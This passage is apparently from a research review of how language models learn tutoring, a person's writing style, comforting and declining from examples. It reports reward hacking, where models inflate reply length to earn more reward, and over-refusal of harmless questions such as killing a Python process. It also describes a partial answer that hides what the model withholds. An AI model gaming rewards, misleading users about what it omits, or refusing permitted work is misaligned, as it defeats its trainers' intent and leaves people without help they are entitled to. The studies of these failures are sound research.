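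Without a guide, the novices averaged 0.84 points below the experts. With the experts' own guide they averaged 0.43 below, and with the guide drawn from conversations they averaged 0.09 above, which was not a statistically significant difference from the experts. GPT-4o's own replies to 122 mistakes also scored about a quarter of a point higher with the conversation-based guide than with the experts' guide.

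The novices' advantage over those using the experts' guide came mainly from caring, where they scored 0.82 points higher. Usefulness did not differ significantly. A habit of opening with praise, which anyone can copy, may explain the difference more simply than a skill that experts show without mentioning. About 60% of the replies written with the conversation-based guide opened with a phrase like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% when GPT-4o had written a guide without seeing any conversations. Eight experienced tutors who rated a sample of replies largely agreed with GPT-4o's scores for caring, so the scores reflect something people recognize, but a stock phrase may be enough to earn them.

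When GPT-4o wrote replies using a college's general tips on correcting students, they scored higher for caring but lower for usefulness than replies it wrote with the conversation-based guide. The conversation-based guide beat the experts' guide mainly on caring, which general advice also provides. It beat general advice on usefulness, but there its lead over the experts' guide was not statistically significant. It combined caring and usefulness well, which is valuable for training novices but is weaker evidence that it captured something the experts could not say. The experts might have assumed that everyone knows to encourage a child, which Collins would call relational tacit knowledge.

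The guides' format may also have mattered. A menu of options is hard for a beginner to use. When GPT-4o had to fit what it learned from the conversations into three steps, its guide helped novices no more than the experts' did.

### Hard for the expert, or hard for anyone

The tutoring experiment suggests that some behavior is hard to explain only for the people who are good at it, and that a model that reads examples of their work can write a more useful explanation than theirs. Spangher and colleagues also used models that read examples to search for criteria, but a large gap remained for stories. The two results are compatible because we don't know how much of the tutors' skill the guide left out. Cho and colleagues didn't compare it with a model trained directly on the tutors' replies.

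Some of what remained in the larger study was easy to name but hard to apply. Two people who examined texts with large gaps often pointed to clear writing, a twist or novelty. Recognizing novelty takes knowledge of other work, which an LLM judge reading one paper at a time may lack. Giving the criteria-based predictor the citation counts of similar papers, without adding any criteria, closed 46% of the gap for citations, but the same kind of information did not narrow the gap for jokes.

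How much a criterion conveys also depends on the judge reading it. In one comparison using the same written criteria for stories, the strongest judge reached an AUC of 0.660 and the weakest reached 0.619, barely above the 0.612 that programs achieved alone. Similarly, Cho and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, gained nothing from the guides it extracted.

Neither study measured comforting, declining or de-escalating, and the caring scores for replies to arithmetic mistakes are only loosely related to comforting. To measure the gap for comforting, researchers would need many replies to similar messages, each judged by the person who received it. Some people want advice and others want company, so pooling their judgements might lead researchers to mistake disagreement for tacit knowledge, as with the Reddit moderators. Using one person's judgements would avoid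 that problem but leave far fewer examples to learn from.

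## Teaching a model one person's manner from a handful of examples

Fine-tuning often takes around a thousand examples, far more than one person will write to get better emails. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) introduced DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization) in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*. It trains a language model to write like a particular person from fewer than ten examples. They trained Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download, and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4. Both models date from 2023 and are much weaker than current ones.

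### Turning four emails into thousands of pairs

DITTO assumes that a person's demonstrations are better, by that person's own standards, than what the model would write in their place. Each demonstration can then be the preferred reply in a preference pair, with one of the model's attempts as the rejected reply, and nobody has to compare the two. Training has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations, and keep a copy of the result as a reference model.
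2. Have the model write several new replies to each demonstration's prompt.
3. Make preference pairs. In 70% of them, a demonstration beats one of the newest replies. In 20%, a demonstration beats a reply from an earlier round. In the other 10%, a reply from a later round beats one from an earlier round.
4. Train the model on these pairs, then return to step 2.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It scores each reply y to a prompt x by how much training has changed the reply's probability:

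r(y) = α log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

Here p is the probability under the model in training, p_ref is the probability under the reference model, and α is a constant, 0.05 in the main experiments. The loss has the same form as for a reward model:

L = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r_preferred − r_rejected))]

At the start, the two models are identical, so every score is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training then makes each token of a 200-token demonstration 5% more probable, and each token of an equally long rejected reply 5% less probable. The scores become roughly 0.5 and −0.5, and the loss falls to about 0.31.

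Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's predictions only at points within the demonstrated replies. DITTO also lowers the probability of the model's typical replies as a whole, including stock phrases in contexts that don't occur in the demonstrations.

Suppose someone answers four different prompts with one email each, and the model writes ten replies to each prompt in each round. Each round gives 4 × 10 = 40 pairs in which the person's email is preferred to the model's reply, so four rounds give 160. Replies from different rounds can also be paired. Four rounds make six combinations of a later and an earlier round, each with 10 × 10 pairs per prompt, which adds 4 × 6 × 100 = 2,400. The total is 2,560 pairs, and training uses only some of them.

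All of these pairs still come from four emails. More attempts by the model show more ways to fail at writing like this person, but they add no information about what the person would write in a new situation.

The rankings are also correct only on average. The model may write a better email than the user did, and training will still make that email less likely. Later rounds are not guaranteed to be better than earlier ones, though Shaikh and colleagues found that they usually were. They also prove that DITTO can surpass its demonstrator if the trained model comes close enough to the best possible one, but checking this would require a measure of the person's true preferences.

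In one set of experiments, the researchers trained models on seven texts by each of 20 authors and had GPT-4 judge which of two new texts was more like the author's. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods, and fine-tuning won about 65%. DITTO did better when the model wrote new replies in every round. In a further test on emails and blog posts, its win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when all the rejected replies came from the start of training. This is probably because once a model has stopped using a cliché, further pairs that penalize it teach very little, while new replies show the faults that remain. Leaving out the pairs that rank later rounds above earlier ones lowered the win rate by only two points.

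### Sixteen people and their emails

Shaikh and colleagues then recruited 16 people from Twitter, many of them PhD students who were used to writing prompts. Each person chose four email tasks, such as asking an advisor for feedback, and wrote two demonstrations for each of two tasks. The researchers kept the other two tasks for testing. Participants could start from a GPT-4 draft, and they often changed nearly half of it.

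Participants also wrote and revised their own instructions for GPT-4. They then compared emails from five methods, two at a time, without knowing which method had produced each email. Each person made 20 choices, and each method appeared in 128 comparisons.

| Method | Model | What the user supplied | Wins out of 128 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | Four demonstrations | 88 | 68.8% |
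| Supervised fine-tuning | Mistral 7B | Four demonstrations | 71 | 55.5% |
| Few-shot prompting | GPT-4 | Four demonstrations | 66 | 51.6% |
| User's own prompt | GPT-4 | Written instructions | 60 | 46.9% |
| No guidance | GPT-4 | Only the task | 35 | 27.3% |

DITTO did significantly better than every other method, but each method contributed only one email per test task, so its 128 comparisons involve 32 emails.

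One participant's demonstration was a breathless email to a friend about a film, with the subject line "WTF even happens in Tenet?" When asked to share a recipe, the model trained with DITTO wrote casually about "lentil bolognese (lentil bolognesa?)". GPT-4, with the demonstrations in its prompt, overdid the style and produced a "bomb-diggity recipe".

Another participant had replaced GPT-4's request for general advice with a question about which faculty members were taking part in a summer program. For a new email about undergraduate research, the trained model asked which programs were still accepting applications. Because the two tasks are so alike, it is unclear whether the model learned to ask for something specific or copied a question from a similar email.

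### What the written prompts show

The participants' own prompts won 60 comparisons, against 35 for GPT-4 with no guidance, so people could put a good deal of what they wanted into words. Still, Shaikh and colleagues report that users found clichés such as "hope this message finds you well" hard to eliminate by prompting. "Don't open with a cliché" is easy to say, so the difficulty in this case was getting GPT-4 to comply.

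The fairest comparison of showing with telling is between GPT-4 prompted with demonstrations and GPT-4 prompted with written instructions, because the model is the same. Demonstrations won only six more comparisons than instructions, which is too small a difference to show which works better. The gap between DITTO and written prompts is much larger, but the two differ in three ways: DITTO uses demonstrations instead of instructions, training instead of prompting, and Mistral instead of GPT-4. To separate these effects, researchers could also train Mistral on the written instructions, for instance by having an LLM judge use them to choose between Mistral's replies.

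The result therefore does not show that these preferences were tacit. The participants described their own taste, and someone else might have described it better, as GPT-4o did for the mathematics tutors. A newer model might also have followed the same instructions more closely.

Demonstrations had a clearer advantage over choosing between replies. One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and also labeled 500 preference pairs. Training on the pairs didn't help when the replies came from the original Mistral model. When they came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, 500 pairs still didn't match DITTO. If both emails in a pair sound generic, choosing the less generic one shows little about what the person would have written.

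Training on so few texts can damage other abilities. One model's score on a coding test fell from 31% to 13% after DITTO, and models replied "I have no idea how to write code." The researchers restored the score by switching off the added weights when a task was unlike the demonstrations.

### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) included DITTO in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, a study of how models can learn behavior suited to particular Arab countries. DITTO can train a model only on prompts for which someone has written a demonstration. Other researchers have used demonstrations to derive a reward that can score replies to new prompts.

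Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, get such a reward by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning:

reward = log [p_fine-tuned(y | x) / p_base(y | x)]

If fine-tuning on the demonstrations made a reply eight times as probable, the reply's reward is log 8, or about 2.1; if it made the reply half as probable, the reward is about −0.7. The researchers then use this reward to train the fine-tuned model on further prompts with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm.

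The main set of demonstrations had 326,000 examples, so the experiment does not show that the method works with a handful. Mistral 7B's average over tests of instruction following, mathematics, science and conversation was 30.0 after fine-tuning and 32.4 after the extra stage. Fine-tuning for longer instead lowered the average to 24.2.

Some of the improvement in conversation may have come from longer answers. When Zhang and colleagues added 9,000 answers by GPT-4 to the demonstrations, the extra stage raised Mistral's win rate on the conversation test from 16.2% to 21.2%, but its length-adjusted win rate fell slightly, from 22.6% to 21.7%. Llama 3 8B, the other model they trained, showed the same pattern.

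When the researchers gave each token its own reward, almost every token earned something, and replies kept getting longer. They stopped this runaway growth by giving the whole reward at the end of the reply. But the total is the same either way, because a reply's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so a longer reply can still earn more.

PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations) uses a reward that people can inspect. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, describe each reply with eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and length. A simple classifier learns to separate demonstrations from the model's replies using these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is log D, where D is the probability the classifier assigns to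 a reply being a demonstration. As reinforcement learning changes the model, the researchers refit the classifier to the model's latest replies.

Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from other language models. In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 replies, half for adults and half for children. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and had an LLM judge compare the model's replies with those it gave before any of this training. The win rates exclude ties.

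| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness alone | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO on demonstrations paired with saved replies | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

With 500 demonstrations, PARED raised the win rate from 57.9% to 65.5%. For Qwen, learning from the demonstrations how to weigh the features worked better than rewarding higher helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Another small model, Gemma 3 4B, did better with the simpler reward, reaching 75.9% compared with 61.8% with PARED.

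When Wiliński and colleagues stopped refitting the classifier, Qwen's replies grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. Inspecting the classifier's weights helped explain the growth, because they showed that it rewarded length. By the end, the classifier ranked a random demonstration above a random reply from the model only about 8% of the time, so the model was earning high rewards while becoming less like its examples. With regular refitting, replies averaged about 648 tokens.

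Restricting the reward to named features also limits what a model can learn from it. In the better reply to the laid-off friend, the mention of Sam would count only if it raised the helpfulness score. Someone has to choose the features in advance, which brings back much of the difficulty of writing a rubric.

### When a habit earns more than a skill

DITTO, Self-Rewarding PPO and PARED all reward a reply for being more typical of the demonstrations than of the model's own output. In an idealized form, the reward is:

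log (frequency among demonstrations / frequency among the model's replies)

Suppose someone demonstrates how to comfort people. In 80% of the demonstrations they respond to a detail the other person mentioned, and in 80% they open with "Oh, love". The model already responds to a detail in 60% of its replies but opens with "Oh, love" in only 10%. Scored separately, responding to a detail gets log(80/60), or about 0.3, and the opening gets log(80/10), or about 2.1. The habit scores about seven times as high as the skill because the model rarely used it before.

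Copying the demonstrator's habitual phrase is a success if a person wants emails in their own voice, but at best a distraction if a developer wants a model to comfort strangers. New samples or a refitted classifier keep the model from overusing the phrase, because the reward for it disappears once the model uses it as often as the demonstrator. The phrase remains, though, because the reward would return if the model used it less often than that.

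In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier can easily come to rely on superficial differences. They trained one to tell human stories from a model's stories, and rewarded the model for writing stories that the classifier labeled as human. When the classifier was given the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. Training was steadier when the classifier was instead given short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone.

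Damani and colleagues' experiment on fixing computer programs comes closer to separating habit from skill. The demonstrations were human corrections, which usually changed only a little code. Models trained only to imitate them learned to make small changes but barely got better at fixing the programs. The researchers suggest that this is because the demonstrations show the size of a change directly but only imply what makes it work. When they also required the corrected programs to pass tests, the success rate rose from 50% to 65% and the changes stayed small.

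More closely matched pairs of replies might help with skills such as comforting, which no program can test. Many participants in the DITTO study wrote their demonstrations by editing a GPT-4 draft, but DITTO did not use those drafts as rejected replies. A draft and its edited version make a closely matched pair, like Baldwin's two films of the same brake conversation. But people also add their own habits when they edit, so a developer would need to ask them to change only what improves the reply.

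## Comforting people in distress: examples written by clinicians

A developer who wants a model to comfort strangers has no obvious person for it to copy, and the strangers may be too distressed to tell good comfort from bad. OpenAI asked clinicians for help. On October 3, 2025, it released an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, which it had trained further to respond to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes this work, which covered users who show signs of psychosis or mania, talk about suicide or self-harm, or rely on the chatbot at the expense of their relationships with other people.

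OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, and 0.15% of a billion is 1.5 million people.

### How OpenAI revised the replies

OpenAI describes a five-step process. It defined the kinds of harm that could occur, then began measuring them with tests, user research and data from real conversations. Outside experts reviewed its definitions and policies. OpenAI then trained the model further and changed the product, measured the results, and revised its work where needed.

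OpenAI relied on detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to teach the model and track how well it was doing. The guides describe the features of sensitive conversations and of wanted and unwanted replies.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part, drawn from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practiced in 60 countries. Each did one or more of these jobs: writing ideal replies, analyzing the model's replies, rating the safety of replies from different models, and giving general advice. The announcement doesn't specify how many wrote ideal replies, or whether those replies were used as training examples, as reference answers for tests, or as both.

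In one of OpenAI's examples, a terrified user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The updated model's reply takes the fear seriously but states plainly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts. It adds that what the user saw in the sky may still feel unexplained, which acknowledges the experience without endorsing the belief. The example shows how to word that balance, which a guide could only describe in a one-line instruction. The reply then goes on to a breathing and grounding exercise, several headings and three lists, which is a lot to read for someone begging for help.

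OpenAI used written guides and clinicians' replies together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. It also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. To separate the effects, a developer could train copies of one model with the guides alone, the replies alone, and both, then ask clinicians who had worked on neither the guides nor the replies to compare the copies.

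### What the scores measure

OpenAI had clinicians rate replies to difficult conversations, and also ran an automated test with more than 1,000 conversations of each kind.

| Kind of conversation | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (677 replies) | 27% | 92% |
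| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 replies) | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% (507 replies) | 50% | 97% |

The two sets of results use different starting points. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, so part of the improvement may come from other differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The percentages are also relative, so a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50 undesired replies per hundred to about 30, or from 10 to about 6.

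The automated test compared two versions of GPT-5, so it tests the update more directly. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the new tests were built around cases in which existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. The August version was therefore likely to score badly, and the rise from 27% to 92% is weak evidence of improvement in ordinary conversations. Language models graded the replies and checked only for content that OpenAI's policies disallow. A reply can pass that check and still be cold, or full of the stock phrases of sympathy that chatbots tend to use.

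The clinicians' ratings are better evidence that the replies improved. But the same network supplied both the ideal replies and the ratings, so the ratings may partly reflect a shared idea of how these replies should sound.

### Whose reply counts as the example

When two clinicians judged whether a reply was desirable, they agreed 71 to 77% of the time, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. If each clinician approved 70% of replies at random, they would still agree on 58% of them (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Agreement of 74%, the middle of the observed range, is only about 38% of the way from 58% to 100%.

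Agreement of 71 to 77% between pairs of clinicians means that three clinicians would be unanimous on only about 57 to 66% of replies. This is because whenever three yes-or-no verdicts are not unanimous, two of the three possible pairs disagree. If clinicians' ideal replies divide their colleagues as much as the model's replies do, a second clinician would reject many of them, so the choice of who writes the examples would shape what the model learns.

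In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) look at why experts disagree. They asked three psychiatrists to score 360 replies by four language models on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session practicing with the scales together. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers often treat as the minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies to suicidal users than about replies to users with ADHD.

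These figures make the disagreement look larger than it was. Reliability is low whenever the replies are similar in quality, even if the raters' scores are close. The average deviation between raters was about half a point on a five-point scale. With just three psychiatrists, one unusual rater also has a large effect on the figures.

One large disagreement, over how well replies made the chatbot's limits clear, was easy to explain. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2 because they did not remind the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The two psychiatrists wanted different things, but neither view was tacit, since each could state theirs in a sentence.

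When two psychiatrists' scores disagree, averaging them gives a number that neither would defend. If clinicians write demonstrations instead, half of them might begin their replies to a certain kind of message with "I'm an AI, not a professional", while half leave it out. The fine-tuning loss is then lowest when the model gives the reminder a probability of 50%, so whether a user sees it would depend on chance.

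Jafari and colleagues doubt that longer discussion would help, because experts who talk until they agree may only be conforming. They recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook before rating, and keeping each outlook's ratings separate. A crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose outlook suits its work. They also suggest more cautious behavior or review by a person when experts strongly disagree about a case.

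But other studies suggest that some disagreement is avoidable, and that the amount depends on what experts are judging. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), agreement between experts, corrected for chance, was 0.80 on how far replies soothed the user but only 0.40 on how far they endorsed what the user said. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement among raters who judged replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, using criteria that the researchers developed with clinicians. These raters were not experts in the field, so their agreement shows that the criteria were clear, but not that experts would accept the verdicts.

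Missing information causes some disagreement too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed physicians' verdicts on 29,511 cases from an OpenAI test of medical replies. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, mostly those where the reply was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty had no effect. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding details to every case would not make experts unanimous.

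These findings suggest that how a developer handles a disagreement between clinicians should depend on its cause. If the clinicians imagine different patients, the developer can describe the patient in more detail. If they disagree about a policy, such as whether to remind users that they are talking to an AI, the developer can decide openly, write the decision into its specification and ask every clinician to follow it. Other differences, such as whether to ask a question first or spend a moment acknowledging the feeling, may show only that there are several good ways to comfort someone. In that case, keeping all of them in the training set would do no harm and might stop the model from learning one clinician's habits.

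Discarding every example that experts disagree on would be a mistake. In Jafari and colleagues' study, it would have removed many of the replies to suicidal users, so the model would have had the fewest examples for the conversations where they matter most.

### What Therabot learned from the wrong examples

Researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing Therabot, a therapy chatbot, since 2019. Its early versions show how much the source of training examples matters. Nicholas Jacobson, one of its creators, described those versions in an interview on the podcast *Depresh Mode* (2025).

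The team first trained a model on posts from online forums where people with mental health problems support one another. Jacobson recalls that when someone said they were depressed and asked what to do, the model replied that it felt depressed every day, had no energy to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over.

Jacobson had chosen forums partly because research suggested that they help people. On a forum, "I feel like that too" can be comforting because it comes from someone who has been through the same thing. A chatbot that writes those words has not, so they only add to the gloom. The original posts helped partly because of who wrote them, and the model could not learn that from the text.

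Next, the team trained a model on transcripts of videos made for trainee therapists. It replied "Mm-hm" and "Go on", and after three to five exchanges told users that their problems stemmed from their relationship with their mother, whom they had not mentioned. The transcripts left out the nod and full attention that accompany a therapist's "Mm-hm" in person.

Finally, the team wrote its own conversations. Experts described what a patient was going through and wrote what Therabot should ideally say, drawing on treatments that had worked in clinical trials. A second expert reviewed each dialogue before it entered the training set. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) lists a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist among the dialogues' developers.

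More than 100 people have spent over 100,000 hours on the project, or about 50 years of full-time work, according to Jacobson's slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, *An Academic Perspective on Developing & Regulating Generative AI for Mental Health*. The total includes development as well as expert fine-tuning, so writing the examples took less time.

According to the slides, clinical experts judged fewer than 15% of replies appropriate when the model was trained on transcripts, and more than 85% when it was trained on the team's own dialogues. Language models also improved a great deal during those years, so the new dialogues may not explain the whole difference. The dialogues also differed from the transcripts in several ways: experts wrote them for a chatbot, used only text, chose the techniques and checked one another's work. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences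 mattered, or whether written instructions would have worked as well.

### The trial and its waiting list

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot on 210 adults recruited through online advertisements. All had significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these. The researchers randomly chose 106 of them to get access to Therabot for eight weeks, with daily prompts to use it during the first four. The other 104 joined a waiting list and got access afterwards.

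National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the results in detail. On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where a drop of five points is clinically meaningful, scores changed as follows:

| Average fall in depression score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After four weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After eight weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

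Anxiety and concerns about weight also fell further in the Therabot group. After four weeks, the differences were d = 0.84 for anxiety and d = 0.82 for weight concerns, using the same measure as the workplace training studies. These effects are large, but the samples were small enough that the true values could plausibly be as low as 0.38 and 0.26.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) leads with a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms among Therabot users, measured against their own symptoms before the trial. People on the waiting list improved by more than half as much, so about half of the reduction would probably have happened without Therabot.

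Comparing Therabot's users with people on a waiting list helps rule out that they simply got better with time, but it cannot show that the words in Therabot's replies made the difference. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so hope or disappointment could have affected their answers. Therabot's users also got daily reminders and spent about six hours writing about their troubles, which might have helped regardless of what the replies said. People on the waiting list could look for treatment elsewhere, but some may have put it off because they expected help soon.

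The trial tested Therabot under human supervision, so users also received care from people. Staff checked Therabot's messages after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice.

A fairer comparison would give the other group a chatbot to talk to as well. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) designed such a trial with 185 adults, comparing a different therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and with a group that only filled in questionnaires. To find out what clinicians' examples add, researchers would need to compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the examples and one without.

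### Real conversations or invented ones

Real therapy sessions contain details nobody would think to invent, but using them can betray the people who took part. Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court* reports that Talkspace, a company that offers therapy by text message, has collected 140 million messages and used its data to help train a chatbot. Users agree to a privacy policy that mentions using their communications to develop new products. EU residents can opt out of some uses of their data. US users have no similar opt-out, though they can ask the company to delete their data.

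Proof News also describes a nurse practitioner who brought a discrimination claim against her former employer. The employer's lawyers got a court order for her records, including her messages to her therapist. Training a chatbot did not cause that disclosure, but it gives a company a reason to keep such records, and keeping them longer can lead to more disclosures.

Deleting names offers limited protection. Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, told Valley News (2026) that someone could probably still identify participants from what they said. His team has never trained Therabot on trial conversations, and would need every participant's consent to do so. Even then, the husbands, mothers and managers mentioned in the conversations would not have consented.

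Invented conversations avoid these problems, but they are often too tidy. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts read Japanese-language counseling sessions in which a language model played the client. They scored the clients' naturalness at 4.65 out of 10 and found them compliant, formal and repetitive. Human writers can do better, but they may also write patients who accept the first good suggestion. A model trained on such conversations would have no examples of how to respond when someone answers, "That's what everyone says." Writers could include failed attempts at comfort and show a good way to recover from them. They could also base invented cases on patterns from real conversations, as OpenAI did for one of its tests of long conversations.

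### Which people and which troubles

OpenAI's clinicians have worked in 60 countries, but we can't tell from that whose replies the model learned from. Suggesting that someone talk to their family may help one person but put another at risk of being thrown out. One of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists similarly said that a reply which suits one community might be completely wrong for another. A single set of replies that clinicians everywhere find acceptable might avoid such mistakes only by being vague. Developers could instead collect several good replies to the same message, each with a note on who sent the message and where they live, so that the model can learn which details should change the answer.

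The range of troubles the examples cover matters as much. OpenAI's 2025 work focused on emergencies and unhealthy attachment, but most people who want comfort are more like the friend who lost a job. If every example of comforting involves a crisis, a model could learn to respond to ordinary sadness with a hotline number. Pairs of similar messages would help, such as "I can't do this anymore" from someone struggling with an evening course and from someone who has just given away their belongings. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test, made with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies.

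### Single replies or whole conversations

Single replies are cheaper to collect than whole conversations and easier to compare, but clinicians reading one reply cannot see what it leads to. One psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study noted that telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive now but delay treatment for years.

Some messages also signal danger only when read with earlier ones. A question about how much of a medicine is safe to take, for example, can look harmless on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to recognize warning signs that build up over a conversation. Another model writes short factual notes about serious risks, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. Clinicians advised on when to create these notes and how far back they should go.

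In OpenAI's tests of long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, the rate of safe replies improved by 50%. The announcement doesn't include the starting rate, and the conversations were deliberately difficult. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, which suggests the extra caution didn't make everyday conversations worse.

In 2026 OpenAI also let users name a trusted person for ChatGPT to contact in a crisis, but Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone already in crisis may find it difficult to set up.

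Whole dialogues like Therabot's can show when to stop asking questions and when to return to something the person said earlier. But the author writes both sides, so the patient always responds to what Therabot should have said. In use, the model has to continue from its own replies, including mistakes, which can build up over a conversation. Clinicians could prepare it for this by taking over conversations that have gone wrong and writing the next reply.

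## Declining a request without giving offence

While an example of comforting shows a model how to help, an example of declining shows it both that it should not do what the person asked and how to tell them so. A developer can get one of these right and the other wrong.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Write me a doctor's note saying I had the flu on Monday." Most people would agree that the chatbot shouldn't forge the note, but it could respond in several ways.

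| Kind of reply | What it might say |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Lecture | "Forging a medical note is dishonest and may be illegal. Trust at work depends on honesty." |
| Partial answer | "Doctors' notes usually give the dates someone was unfit for work. Many employers ask for one only after several days." |
| Refusal with an alternative | "I can't write a note in a doctor's name. A lot of employers don't need one for a single day, though. Want help with a message to your manager?" |

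The flat refusal doesn't help the person, and the lecture repeats what they already know. In the partial answer, the chatbot offers something useful but never admits that the note is missing. In the refusal with an alternative, it makes clear what it won't do and still helps the person. But if the person had asked "What does a doctor's note usually say?", even the kindest refusal would be a mistake, because that question is harmless.

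### How alarming words came to trigger refusals

Early chat models often made that mistake. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, then changed a few words to make 200 contrasting questions that a model should refuse. For instance, they paired killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) with killing a person. Meta's Llama 2, run with the company's standing instructions, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22%. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it objected that the request was harmful and illegal. Röttger and colleagues blamed "lexical overfitting", models reacting too strongly to particular words.

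Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced much of the problem to the opening sentence of the refusals in the training examples. Most refusals in the dataset they studied open with a stock statement such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" and then give reasons. They took small models with no previous chat training and fine-tuned them on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 refusals, varying only the form of the refusals. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

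| Form of the refusals | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered, in two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reasons | 39% | 2% and 2% |
| Stock statement alone | 48% | 3% and 2% |
| One of 15 different statements, then reasons | 55% | 2% and 2% |
| Reasons, then stock statement | 60% | 2% and 4% |
| Reasons alone | 71% | 2% and 6% |
| Reasons alone, naming the requested act | 80% | 4% and 5% |

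The fine-tuning loss may explain this. If every refusal opens with the same words, the model can predict them once it can distinguish refusal examples from ordinary ones, and a word like "kill" is often enough for that. If a refusal opens with "Counterfeiting money is illegal", the model has to identify what the person wants to do to predict the opening. Repeating the same opening seems to matter more than the apology. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every set of reasons, the model still answered only 44% of the harmless questions.

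They also tried adding the stock statement only to the 51 or so refusals of requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, down from 88% with reasons alone. The apparent effect was strongest for "money", where the figure fell from 60% to 36%. Most of that drop had nothing to do with the word, since the figure also fell to 42% when the chosen word was any of the other four.

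However, training on reasons alone made the model's manner worse. When asked how to blow up a house, it lectured the user that this was highly illegal and dangerous, but never said that it wouldn't help. The examples that best taught the model when to decline also taught it to do so unpleasantly. A refusal that says in its first sentence what the model won't do, such as "I can't write a note in a doctor's name", might avoid both problems.

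### Needless refusal in 2025 and 2026

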